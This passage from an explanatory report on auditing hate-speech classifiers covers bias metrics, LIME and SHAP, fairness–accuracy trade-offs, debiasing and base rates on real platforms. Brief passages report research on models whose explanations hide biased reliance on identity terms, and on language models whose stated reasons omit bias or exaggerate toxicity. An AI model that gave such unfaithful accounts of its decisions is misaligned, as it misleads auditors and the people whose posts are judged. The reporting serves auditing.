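The word lists may also explain part of the ranking. The gender lists are mostly pairs such as "king" and "queen", which differ in little except gender. The religion lists are not paired. One includes "sultan" and "turban" and the other "cross" and "trinity", which would have different neighbours even in text without prejudice. The ethnicity lists contain Chinese, Hispanic and white surnames, but there is no list for Black people.

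The ranking matches the results from the team's template sentences, where the classifier's scores differed more by religion than by gender. But with only two attributes to compare, a random ranking would match half the time.

### Does the score predict unfair decisions?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this for the most common embedding measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a word *w* and two lists *A* and *B*, WEAT calculates

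*s*(*w*) = average of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − average of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

It then compares these values for two more lists. For example, it can measure whether career words are closer to male words and family words closer to female words. Unlike the PwC score, it keeps the direction of the association.

The researchers trained word vectors, measured their WEAT score, built a system on them and measured how its precision and recall differed between groups. They repeated this with vectors altered to be more or less biased, which gave them hundreds of trained models. Some models worked out which person a pronoun refers to. Others detected hate speech in English and Spanish using a convolutional network, the same broad type as the PwC classifier.

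For pronouns, the researchers found a moderate positive correlation using word2vec embeddings and none using fastText embeddings. For English hate speech, they found no overall relationship between WEAT and the gap between tweets targeting men and tweets targeting women. For recall, the correlation was positive when they altered the finished vectors and negative when they altered the training text, so the two cancelled out. In Spanish, they found no positive correlation for gender and one isolated positive result for migrants, which they thought was probably noise.

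The choice of embedding method could reverse the gap in precision between hate aimed at men and hate aimed at women. Before any alteration, detectors built on fastText had 10 points higher precision for hate aimed at men, while those built on word2vec had 4 points lower. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise testing the finished application directly.

This study is open to a good objection, because its WEAT lists concerned careers, science and the arts, which have little to do with hate speech. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, therefore took the lists from the test data and repeated the comparison with 45 sets of vectors. For pronouns, the correlation with WEAT rose to between 0.83 and 0.91. For hate speech, they compared dialects as well as genders and added a second embedding measure. The correlations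 there stayed between −0.23 and 0.33, and only one of the 24 was significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

They suggest that hate speech is different because a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful. A measure based only on single words doesn't account for how those words are used in the sentence.

### After fixed word vectors

Most newer classifiers are built on language models, which calculate a different vector for "gay" in an insult than in a self-description, so the word has no fixed vector to test. Some replacement tests measure whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to similar ones without the stereotype. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) instead compares the directions inside the model that represent concepts such as gender and occupation.

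It is also uncertain whether these tests predict how fair a classifier will be. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, compared scores from three of them with the fairness of toxicity classifiers built on three language models. One test's scores correlated positively with unfairness, one's negatively and one's inconsistently. These patterns appeared only on a test set that the researchers had balanced between groups. Removing bias from the language models before building the classifiers did not make most of the classifiers fairer.

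The best evidence for a link comes from other tasks. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) gave four language models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and recorded how the choice of occupation changed with the pronoun's gender. It applied this measure to both the models' raw word probabilities and their answers to prompts, and the two sets of biases had a correlation of at least 0.94. But this correlation is across occupations within each model. It shows that a model's most skewed occupations stay the most skewed, which doesn't help an auditor predict which of two models is fairer. Prompting also more than halved the average bias of Llama 3 70B, despite the high correlation.

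In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) reduced gender stereotypes in three language models instead of only correlating scores. Predictions about credit, income and employment then became fairer in most settings.

In August 2026, however, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) reported a wide gap between the status models associate with a surname and the surname's effect on their decisions. Seven of eight models associated elite Chilean surnames with high status more than they did common surnames. For Gemini 3.6 Flash the difference was 62 percentage points, yet its ratings of otherwise identical applicants hardly changed with the surname. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few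 models.

A bad embedding score for a group is therefore a reason to test a hate-speech classifier more thoroughly on that group, but a good score doesn't justify skipping the test.

### How LIME and SHAP divide up a score

LIME and SHAP work on the classifier's outputs. Both remove or mask words, watch how the score changes and assign each word a share of the result. Suppose a classifier gives the harmless post "Gay wedding!" a score of 0.40, and gives these scores to its shortened versions:

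| Words left in | Score |
|---|---|
| gay, wedding | 0.40 |
| gay | 0.50 |
| wedding | 0.05 |
| none | 0.10 |

SHAP adds the words in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.40 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so its share is 0.375. The share of "wedding" is the average of −0.05 and −0.10, or −0.075. The two shares add up to 0.30, the difference between the scores of the full post and an empty one.

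LIME fits a simple formula to the same kind of data:

score ≈ *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub>

Each *z* is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. LIME chooses the weights *w* that minimize the squared errors, and counts versions close to the original post more heavily. If all four versions counted equally here, the weights would equal SHAP's shares.

A post of 20 words has more than a million shortened versions, so the tools try only a sample of them. They need no access to the model's internals, so Hartmann and colleagues could also use SHAP on commercial services.

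### What the tools revealed about the PwC classifier

The PwC team published a LIME analysis of one tweet. "Filthy" and "sick" pushed the score up, while "vote" and "liberals" pushed it down. The team then used SHAP to find the most influential words across many comments, and most were swear words. Singh and colleagues concluded that strong language drives the classifier's predictions.

That is believable, because about 90% of the "hateful" training tweets were apparently labelled offensive without attacking a group. It may also be a fault in a hate-speech classifier, but the team presented it only as an insight into how the model detects hate.

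The team asked whether the model could tell "I am Gay" from a use of the word as an insult, but the published results don't answer this. The SHAP analysis covered hateful comments in particular, so it couldn't show which words cause harmless comments to be flagged. A list of influential words also doesn't show whether the model takes account of the words around them.

### Finding reliance on identity terms

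Explanations can be more useful when an auditor looks specifically at identity terms. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of explanation methods on hate-speech models. For each comment, they compared how much weight a method gave to words such as "black" or "Muslim" with how much the model's score changed when they swapped the group mentioned.

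The best methods were good at finding biased predictions. In a set of 4,000 predictions about comments that mention race, a swap changed predictions by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half where identity terms had the most weight, but by only 0.09 points in the other half. Deleting one word at a time and watching the score was one of the simplest methods and one of the strongest.

Explanations were much less reliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Swapping the groups named in a sample of comments worked better and often took less computing. An auditor who already knows which words to swap therefore gains little from an explanation tool, though the tool may still help find influential words that nobody thought to test.

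### Necessity and sufficiency

A single importance score for a word can mean two different things, which Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) separate in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. A word is necessary if changing it usually changes the classifier's decision, and sufficient if keeping it usually preserves the decision when other words change.

The word "women" should be highly necessary for a classifier to label "I hate women" as hate speech, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. But it shouldn't be sufficient, because mentioning women isn't hateful. The researchers estimate necessity and sufficiency by blanking out words, having a language model trained on harmless text fill the gaps, and counting how often the classifier's decision changes.

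They tried this on six classifiers, using hateful sentences from *HateCheck*, and compared the results with the classifiers' errors on neutral and positive sentences. These are the figures for "Muslims" in three of them:

| Training labels | Sufficiency | SHAP | LIME | Harmless mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson tweets, hate speech | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.002 | 78% |
| Davidson tweets, abuse | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.032 | 22% |
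| Another set of tweets, abuse | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.042 | 78% |

LIME gave the word almost no weight in the first classifier, which flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims. SHAP gave nearly the same value for the second and third classifiers, although one made over three times as many of these errors as the other. Sufficiency correctly distinguished between those two classifiers.

Low necessity scores for identity terms indicated a different fault. The third classifier had the lowest scores, and it flagged 37% of sentences that abuse objects, such as one about not being able to stand cauliflower.

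The method needs about 100 altered versions for each word, plus a language model to write them. An auditor can find the 78% error rate with less work by running the harmless sentences through the classifier. The two scores are more useful afterwards, when an engineer wants to know whether the classifier reacts too strongly to the group's name or ignores who is being attacked.

### Explanations that only look right

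LIME can give different explanations for the same post. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists repeated runs, different samples and minor changes to the input among the causes, and warns about computing time. An auditor should at least repeat the analysis and report how much the word weights vary.

Deleting words also produces broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's scores for them may be unreliable. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps with natural text. On hateful and offensive posts, its word rankings matched the words people marked as important much better than LIME's did.

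But agreement with people tests plausibility, meaning whether an explanation seems reasonable to a human. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes faithfulness as reflecting how the model really reached its result. If a classifier flagged a post because it mentioned Muslims, an explanation that highlighted a slur in the same post would seem more plausible but be wrong. Mihaila and colleagues also tested only posts that the classifier had classified correctly, while auditors mostly need explanations of its mistakes.

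Earlier research reviewed by Wang and colleagues showed that a developer can even train a model so that explanation tools give little weight to sensitive words while its predictions remain biased. Wang and colleagues tested a milder case by training models to rely less on identity terms. Deleting single words still exposed the remaining bias, but methods based on the models' internal attention weights became much worse at detecting it.

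### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can also explain a decision in ordinary sentences, which are easier for a moderator to read than a list of word weights but may not reflect what drove the decision. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compares the factors that a model's explanation implies were important with those that change its answer. A second language model rewrites the question to change one factor at a time, and a statistical model estimates each factor's effect. On a social bias task, this method revealed cases where the explanations left out the influence of bias.

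The same check would work in moderation. Suppose a model removes a post in which a man calls himself a Muslim, and outputs "aggressive tone" as the reason. If it leaves the post up when the auditor changes only "Muslim" to "Christian", the stated reason was at best incomplete.

*Explain the Flag* (2026), which had people rate explanations of hate-speech decisions, found that explanations for misclassified texts tended to include extra details to justify the result. Some also exaggerated how toxic a text was. A moderator who relied on such an explanation could become more confident in a wrong decision.

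Asking a model whether its own predictions were biased doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-4B judge 4,000 of its predictions. The 86 it labelled biased changed less on average when the group was swapped than those it labelled unbiased. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better but was less reliable than the best word-importance methods.

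## Does making a classifier fairer make it less accurate?

When an audit finds that a classifier treats groups unequally, engineers can try to fix it. The fix sometimes lets more abuse through, and the company may object to it for that reason. In several published experiments, though, accuracy fell only slightly or not at all, and biased labels can make the loss look larger than it is.

Closing a gap between groups can make a classifier less accurate overall. People often confuse this problem with a conflict between fairness measures, where closing one gap opens another. Better data or training can often ease the conflict with accuracy, but the conflict between measures follows from arithmetic.

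### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose a share *p* of the *N* comments about a group are hateful. A classifier with a true positive rate (recall) of *TPR* correctly flags *p* × *TPR* × *N* of them. If its precision is *PPV*, then for each correct flag there are (1 − *PPV*) / *PPV* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* harmless comments gives the false positive rate:

*FPR* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*) / *PPV* × *TPR*

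Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this identity for tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. It holds for any classifier that gives yes-or-no answers. Here are two groups with 1,000 comments each, for which a classifier has the same precision and recall:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments (flagged) | 200 (160) | 500 (400) |
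| Harmless comments (flagged) | 800 (40) | 500 (100) |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |

The classifier is four times as likely to flag a harmless comment about group B as one about the other group, only because more of the comments about group B are hateful. If the platform wants a false positive rate of 5% for both groups and keeps recall at 80%, precision for group B has to rise to 94%, which no longer matches precision for the other group. If it also wants equal precision, recall for group B has to fall to 20%, which leaves 400 of the 500 hateful comments about that group unflagged.

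Real differences in prevalence can be large. Jigsaw's toxicity rates are 28% for comments that mention homosexuality and 8% for all comments. A classifier with 80% precision and 80% recall on both sets would have a false positive rate of 7.8% on the first and 1.7% on the second.

This arithmetic was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool for American courts. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both claims were correct, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended. At those rates, equal precision and recall would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The tool also had higher recall for them, which widened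 the gap.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Applied to hate speech, their three conditions are:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the comments about a group that score 0.7, 70% are hateful, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class:** harmless comments have the same average score whichever group they mention.
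- **Balance for the positive class:** hateful comments have the same average score whichever group they mention.

All three can hold at once only if the classifier can predict perfectly or hateful comments are equally common for every group. Even coming close to all three requires being close to one of those two cases. The theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so human moderators would face the same limit. Yes-or-no flags allow one more exception. A classifier that never flags a harmless comment has a precision of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for every group, even if it misses some abuse.

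Template tests usually contain the same sentences for each group, so prevalence is equal by design. A classifier can therefore pass every fairness measure on templates and still be unable to pass them all on a real platform, where prevalence can differ between groups.

### The accuracy frontier

For the conflict with accuracy, the useful concept is the Pareto frontier. Suppose engineers have built four versions of a classifier:

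| Version | Accuracy | Gap in accuracy between groups |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 6 points |
| B | 89% | 2 points |
| C | 88% | 4 points |
| D | 86% | 1 point |

C is never the best choice, because B is both more accurate and fairer. The other three are on the frontier, since switching between any two of them improves one measure and worsens the other. A company can therefore point to a trade-off to defend the gap in A, but not the gap in C.

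Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, traced such a frontier for real classifiers. They defined fairness as equal accuracy for two groups. Training can't optimize this directly, because it adjusts the model in many tiny steps, and accuracy changes only when a score crosses the threshold. They therefore needed a measure that changes smoothly.

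The usual one is cross-entropy. For a comment with label *y* (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless) and score *ŷ*, it is

−[*y* log *ŷ* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *ŷ*)]

A toxic comment that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3. Gupta and colleagues used a weighted version (WCE), in which the rarer label counts for more. Their fairness loss, Group Accuracy Parity or GAP, is the squared difference between the two groups' losses:

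*GAP* = (*WCE*<sub>1</sub> − *WCE*<sub>0</sub>)²

Two groups can have the same average loss but different numbers of errors if the model is more confident about one group. Minimising GAP is therefore not strictly equivalent to equalising accuracy, although the paper presents it that way. In the experiments, however, the accuracy gap nearly vanished.

The researchers then trained models to minimise α × *WCE* + (1 − α) × *GAP*. At α = 1 only the ordinary loss counts, and at α = 0 only fairness does. Normally each α needs its own training run, but they trained a second network that supplies the classifier's weights for any α. This cut the time for five values of α from about 500 minutes to 260.

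They used two datasets. One was the Davidson tweets, with hate speech and offensive language merged, divided by a program into African American English (AAE) and other English. The other was a set of about 90,000 online comments, divided by whether they target men or women. These are the results for a classifier based on the language model BERT:

| α | Tweets: overall accuracy | Tweets: gap between dialects | Comments: overall accuracy | Comments: gap between genders |
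|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 5.9 points | 84.7% | 3.9 points |
| 0.75 | 88.5% | 4.2 | 84.6% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 2.7 | 84.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 87.7% | 1.2 | 84.5% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 87.3% | 0.1 | 84.4% | 0.3 |

Closing the dialect gap lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points, and closing the gender gap lowered it by only 0.3. The 1.6-point drop combines a 2.8-point gain on tweets in African American English with a 3.0-point loss on tweets in other English.

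Accuracy also understates the loss in performance. On the gender data, the F1 score fell from 0.65 to 0.58 while accuracy barely changed. About 86% of those comments are harmless, so a program that never flagged anything would be more accurate than any classifier in the last two columns.

### Changing the training data

As a remedy, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw proposed adding harmless examples that mention the affected group, so that "gay" appears more often in ordinary sentences in the training data. Collecting more data of the same kind can also help. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained language models on growing portions of two datasets. On Jigsaw's large collection of news comments, the gap in error rates kept shrinking even after accuracy had levelled off, so stopping data collection at that point would have missed a gain in fairness. On HateXplain,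 a much smaller set of social media posts, the gap fluctuated without a clear trend.

Changing the mix of the training data doesn't always make a classifier fairer. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) describes a training set rebuilt to remove "representation bias." Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.7%, and the differences between dialects stayed about the same.

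Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tried removing data instead. From about 86,000 tweets, they kept only the third that were hardest for a model to learn, on the theory that easy examples teach it shortcuts such as "swear words mean toxic". They also tried correcting labels. They used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite toxic-labelled AAE tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier rated the new version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless, which changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and, on average, agreed with 84% of them.

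The table compares these methods with ordinary training and with two methods that change how the model learns. The middle columns give the share of harmless tweets wrongly flagged. The last column gives the difference in the share of tweets flagged between African American and white authors, measured on a separate set of tweets with no toxicity labels.

| Method | F1 | Naming a minority group | Containing swear words | In AAE | Gap between authors |
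|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.3% | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| Keeping only hard examples | 92.6% | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| Discouraging reliance on swear words | 85.6% | 14.0% | 43.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Discouraging reliance on dialect | 92.3% | not reported | not reported | 16.1% | 5.1 |
| Correcting AAE labels | 91.6% | not reported | not reported | 12.7% | 3.7 |

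Keeping only hard examples reduced wrongful flags without lowering F1, but it barely changed the gap between the two groups of authors. Relabelling reduced both dialect and racial bias the most, which is why Zhou and colleagues recommend better labels over automatic debiasing. They warn against using GPT-3's rewrites in practice, since it was probably trained on few varieties of AAE, and suggest recruiting AAE speakers to label tweets instead. Their comparison between authors assumes that both groups are equally likely to write toxic tweets.

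They also tried the debiasing methods on the Davidson tweets, which make up about two-thirds of the PwC classifier's data. The methods produced degenerate behaviour, which they attribute to how Davidson's team collected the tweets. So an auditor should be wary if a company promises to fix a model like PwC's by debiasing it without replacing the data.

### Changing how the model learns

Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others. The simplest version gives extra weight to the rarer label, but that doesn't make the groups equal. Gupta and colleagues' starting classifier used such weights and still had a 5.9-point gap between dialects.

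Zhou and colleagues used a related method for the two "discouraging" rows in the table. They trained the main model together with a crude one whose only input was either the number of swear words or the estimated dialect. The crude model handled the cases that these shortcuts explained, so the main model had to learn from other features. They then discarded the crude model.

Discouraging a classifier from relying on swear words reduced wrongful flags on tweets containing them, but it also lowered F1 by almost seven points and increased wrongful flags on tweets that merely name a minority group. Another version of the method appeared to reduce the share of harmless tweets with slurs that were wrongly flagged from 86% to 71%. The published percentages fit a test set with only 14 such tweets, so the improvement was probably two tweets.

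In adversarial training, a second model learns to predict the group from the classifier's internal representation of the text, while the classifier learns to make those predictions fail. A classifier that retains no information about dialect can't treat dialects differently. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which this approach improved fairness only slightly. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, an adversarial method reduced the dialect gap from 5.9 points to 2.4 but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, a worse trade-off than GAP's. That comparison favours GAP, though, because the adversarial method aims for equal false positive rates and the researchers compared accuracy.

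In the RoBERTa experiments, debiasing made it much harder to identify a tweet's dialect from the model, with accuracy falling from 83% to less than 35% in most cases. It also slightly improved hate-speech detection, but the gap in false positive rates between dialects hardly changed. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept evidence that a group is harder to identify from a model as evidence that the model treats the group equally.

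A narrower remedy penalises the model for relying on identity terms. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) uses an explanation algorithm to estimate how much words such as "Muslim" and "black" contribute to a score regardless of context. During training, the loss grows with that contribution, so the model has to rely more on the surrounding words. The resulting model wrongly flagged far less news text containing such terms, and it performed as well or better on the kind of data it was trained on.

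News articles are almost all harmless, so that test can't show whether the classifier misses attacks. The penalty could make it miss some, because identity terms are often necessary to recognise an attack. The results on ordinary data suggest that this was not a large problem overall, but an auditor should check recall for each group.

Debiasing that works for one attribute may not work for another. When Wang and colleagues debiased models trained on Jigsaw comments, religious bias decreased in 96% of cases, but racial bias decreased in only 50% and gender bias in 46%.

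### Changing the thresholds

Engineers can also change how they use the model's scores without changing the model itself. In the earlier example with eight comments, no single threshold classifies every comment correctly, because a harmless comment about gay people scores 0.70 and a hateful comment on another subject scores 0.65. Thresholds of 0.75 for comments about gay people and 0.5 for the rest classify all eight correctly, so fairness and accuracy both improve in this example.

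Baldini and colleagues tested more general versions of this idea. They compared comments that mention a topic with comments that don't, and measured unfairness as the larger of the gaps in recall and false positive rate. A method by Hardt and colleagues changes some of the classifier's decisions at random, with probabilities chosen to equalise both rates across the two groups. It reduced the gap considerably but lost some accuracy. A second method, the Fair Score Transformer, adjusts the classifier's scores and lets the user choose how much accuracy to give up. In the best case, it halved the gap with a 2% loss of accuracy.

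These are the gaps for BERT on Jigsaw's comments:

| Comments that mention | Before | After adjusting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Muslims | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Jews | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Race | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Gender | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| LGBT people | 0.15 | 0.15 |

These methods run on a laptop in seconds or minutes, so a company has little reason to say that trying them is too expensive. Changing a single threshold for all comments also gave some good results on Jigsaw's data but did little on HateXplain.

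One practical objection is that the platform has to detect which group each comment mentions before it can apply the right rule, and it will make mistakes. Another is that random changes mean two people who post the same sentence may be treated differently, which would be hard to justify to the one whose post is removed. Some people will also object on principle to setting different standards for comments about different groups, even to correct the model's own bias.

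### How much is luck?

Baldini and colleagues trained 14 language models of different sizes and found that fairness varied more than accuracy. Model size explained little of the variation in fairness. Fairness varied even within the same model when they changed only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and some of the starting weights. For the large model DeBERTa on HateXplain, balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while the fairness gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

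A company could therefore train a model twice, apply a useless remedy the second time and report a large improvement in fairness. An auditor should ask for results from several runs with and without the remedy. Developers can also use the variation between runs to improve fairness with little effort, by training several models and keeping the fairest of the accurate ones. They then need to confirm the choice on fresh data, because the chosen model may have done well on the first test set only by chance.

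### Language models that follow instructions

Developers who use a prompted language model can try to make it fairer by rewording the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested three language models with two prompts meant to encourage fairness, "fairness instruction" and "fairness imagination". For one model, their measure of the disparity in false positive rates between religions was 7.0 with "fairness instruction" and 32.5 with "fairness imagination". Accuracy was 78% and 73% respectively, so the fairer prompt was also more accurate. The other two models also had smaller disparities with "fairness instruction", and their accuracy was higher or almost the same.

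In the same comparison, a model trained in the ordinary way was more accurate, at 86%. Its disparity in false positive rates was only 5.8, but its disparity in false negative rates was 30.9, compared with 4 to 9 for the prompted models. Whether it is fairer than the prompted models depends on whether the auditor measures wrongful flags or missed abuse.

Prompts can also shift a problem to another group. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech to the prompt, one model's excess errors on attacks against immigrants rose. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) proposes having language models judge posts while playing members of different identity groups. This could add perspectives that the usual labellers lack, but someone still has to ask real members of those groups whether they agree with the models' judgments.

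### When the labels are biased

All the accuracy figures so far depend on the labels. If the labels are biased against a group, a classifier that copies the bias scores higher than one that doesn't.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AAE tweets are really abusive, but labellers who don't know the dialect also mark 180 harmless ones as abusive.

| Classifier | Accuracy according to the labels | True accuracy |
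|---|---|---|
| Flags all 280 tweets labelled abusive | 100% | 82% |
| Flags only the 100 abusive tweets | 82% | 100% |

An auditor who trusted the labels would conclude that switching to the second classifier costs 18 points of accuracy, when it actually gains 18.

*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) makes a general version of this argument. It treats the available data as a distorted version of ideal data and proves that ideal distributions always exist on which one classifier is both as fair and as accurate as possible. The same classifier can appear less accurate when tested on the distorted data. The paper also shows when collecting more data can reduce the trade-off.

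The proof doesn't establish that the ideal data describe the real world, so an auditor can't use it to blame the labels for every loss of accuracy. A trade-off between fairness and accuracy might be real if, for example, hatred of one group is mostly veiled and the model can catch more of it only by flagging more harmless comments. To show that a trade-off comes from the labels, an auditor needs separate evidence that the labels are wrong.

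There is evidence that dialect biases the labels. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them it was probably in African American English (AAE). Zhou and colleagues warn that the F1 scores in their comparison are not fully reliable, because a model can score well by exploiting the bias in the test labels. The 0.7-point loss from relabelling AAE tweets may therefore not reflect a real drop in accuracy.

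Biased labels can also make a fairness measure point the wrong way. Of the 9,027 AAE tweets in the Davidson data, 97% are labelled hateful or offensive, compared with 75% of the others, so flagging more of them tends to raise measured accuracy. An earlier version of the Pareto research, by Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Fairly Accurate*, includes false positive rates by dialect, which the 2025 paper does not. With these and the published accuracies, it is possible to work out what equalising accuracy did to every 1,000 tweets:

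| Per 1,000 tweets | AAE, most accurate version | AAE, equalised version | Other English, most accurate version | Other English, equalised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmless but flagged | 4 | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Labelled toxic but not flagged | 114 | 83 | 46 | 67 |
| All flagged tweets | 857 | 887 | 720 | 706 |

By the paper's measure this succeeded, because accuracy became almost equal across groups and overall accuracy fell by only half a point. But the classifier became more accurate for AAE mainly by flagging more AAE tweets. If many of the toxic labels on those tweets are wrong, the "fairer" version silences more harmless speech than the original did.

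The false positive rate for AAE fell from 13.3% to 8.8% on the test data, which seems to contradict this, but the improvement amounts to only about three tweets. The whole dataset has just 302 AAE tweets labelled harmless, and a fifth of them, about 60, were in the test set. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be biased and leave correcting them to future research.

### What the auditor should report

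The equalised classifier would have met a single pass mark such as "the accuracy gap must be below two points". A company can also meet such a target by making its classifier less accurate for the group it used to classify more accurately. The auditor can expose both problems by publishing recall and the false positive rate for each group and having people who know the dialect relabel a sample of the test data.

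The report should also show the frontier, or at least the alternatives the company tried, with results from several training runs. If another available version is better on every measure, the company can't defend the current one as a trade-off. If the current version is on the frontier, the company has made a choice between people's interests that the auditor can describe but can't settle by calculation. Gupta and colleagues note that the people affected may not know what they prefer until they see how the system performs at different settings, which is a reason to show them the options before anyone decides.

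The frontier should also be reported with a date, because it may shift as the content being moderated changes. Gallaga reports in *To Spot Toxic Speech Online, Try AI* that De-Arteaga, who co-wrote the 2025 Pareto paper, thinks high fairness and high accuracy are both achievable, but that the algorithms may need continual updating and adapting to the content they moderate.

Finally, readers need to know who chose the current setting, when, and why. An engineer might leave α at 1 because it is the default, while a policy team might choose the same value after comparing five settings and deciding that a 5.9-point gap is acceptable. Only the policy team could explain the choice to the people whose posts are removed.

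## What changes when the classifier is used on a real platform?

Two-thirds of the tweets in the PwC test set were labelled hateful. On a real platform the share is usually below 2%, and that difference alone can make nearly all of a classifier's flags wrong, even if nearly all were right on the test set. An auditor of a working system also has to examine parts that don't exist before deployment, such as thresholds, human reviewers and appeals.

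### Why most flags can be wrong

Recall depends only on the hateful posts and the false positive rate only on the harmless ones, so neither changes with how common hate speech is. Precision does. If a share *p* of posts are hateful, then

precision = (*p* × recall) / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate)

The PwC classifier had a recall of about 87% and a false positive rate of about 8%. Here is what those rates produce for every 100,000 posts:

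| Share of posts that are hateful | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% (the PwC test set) | 57,420 | 2,720 | 95% |
| 1% | 870 | 7,920 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 87 | 7,992 | 1% |

The model is the same in every row. For half its flags to be correct when 1% of posts are hateful and recall is unchanged, it would need a false positive rate below 0.9%, about a ninth of its current rate. If 0.1% of posts were hateful, it would need a rate below 0.09%.

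The two rates wouldn't be exactly the same on a real platform. Many of the harmless tweets in the PwC data came from searches for slurs and political keywords, so they are probably harder to classify than ordinary posts such as jokes and football scores. The false positive rate on a platform could therefore be lower. But the classifier apparently learned to flag offensive language of all kinds. Suppose 1% of posts are hate speech and another 5% are merely offensive, and the classifier flags 87% of both along with 8% of everything else. Only about 7% of the flagged posts would then be hate speech.

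An auditor can measure precision on a platform by having people label a sample of the flagged posts. Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed posts are scattered among the unflagged ones. In the 1% row, only 130 of the roughly 91,000 unflagged posts are hateful, so a labeller would have to read about 700 of them, on average, to find one miss. Companies therefore tend to know more about the posts they wrongly remove than about the hateful posts they leave up.

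### One day of Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, built a test set with realistic proportions of hateful, offensive and neutral tweets. They drew 12 random samples of 20,000 tweets each from all of the about 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. Eight samples each cover one language, and the other four each cover a country where most tweets are in English. Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

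On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, with rates ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones.

The team then measured the average precision of publicly available classifiers. To calculate it, they ranked all the tweets by the classifier's score, noted the precision at each hateful tweet, and averaged the results. If the only two hateful tweets rank first and fourth, for example, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, which average to 75%. Across all the models, average precision was 87.2% on *HateCheck*'s artificial sentences, 40% on academic test sets and 9.4% on the real tweets.

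These three figures have very different baselines. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful texts, which is about 70% for *HateCheck* and 0.7% for the real tweets. So the models did far better than chance on the tweets, and much of the drop could come from the rarity of hate speech. But a moderator working through a queue of flags faces that rarity too, so the low figure is the one that predicts what the queue will look like.

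The results for Perspective, which beat the other models in every language but German, vary a lot:

| Sample | Academic test sets | *HateCheck* | Real tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 19% | 90% | 10% |
| English | 53% or 59% | 95% | 10% |
| French | 40% | 97% | 38% |
| German | 54% | 96% | 19% |
| Indonesian | 66% | not covered | 11% |
| Portuguese | 31% | 95% | 15% |
| Spanish | 51% | 96% | 34% |
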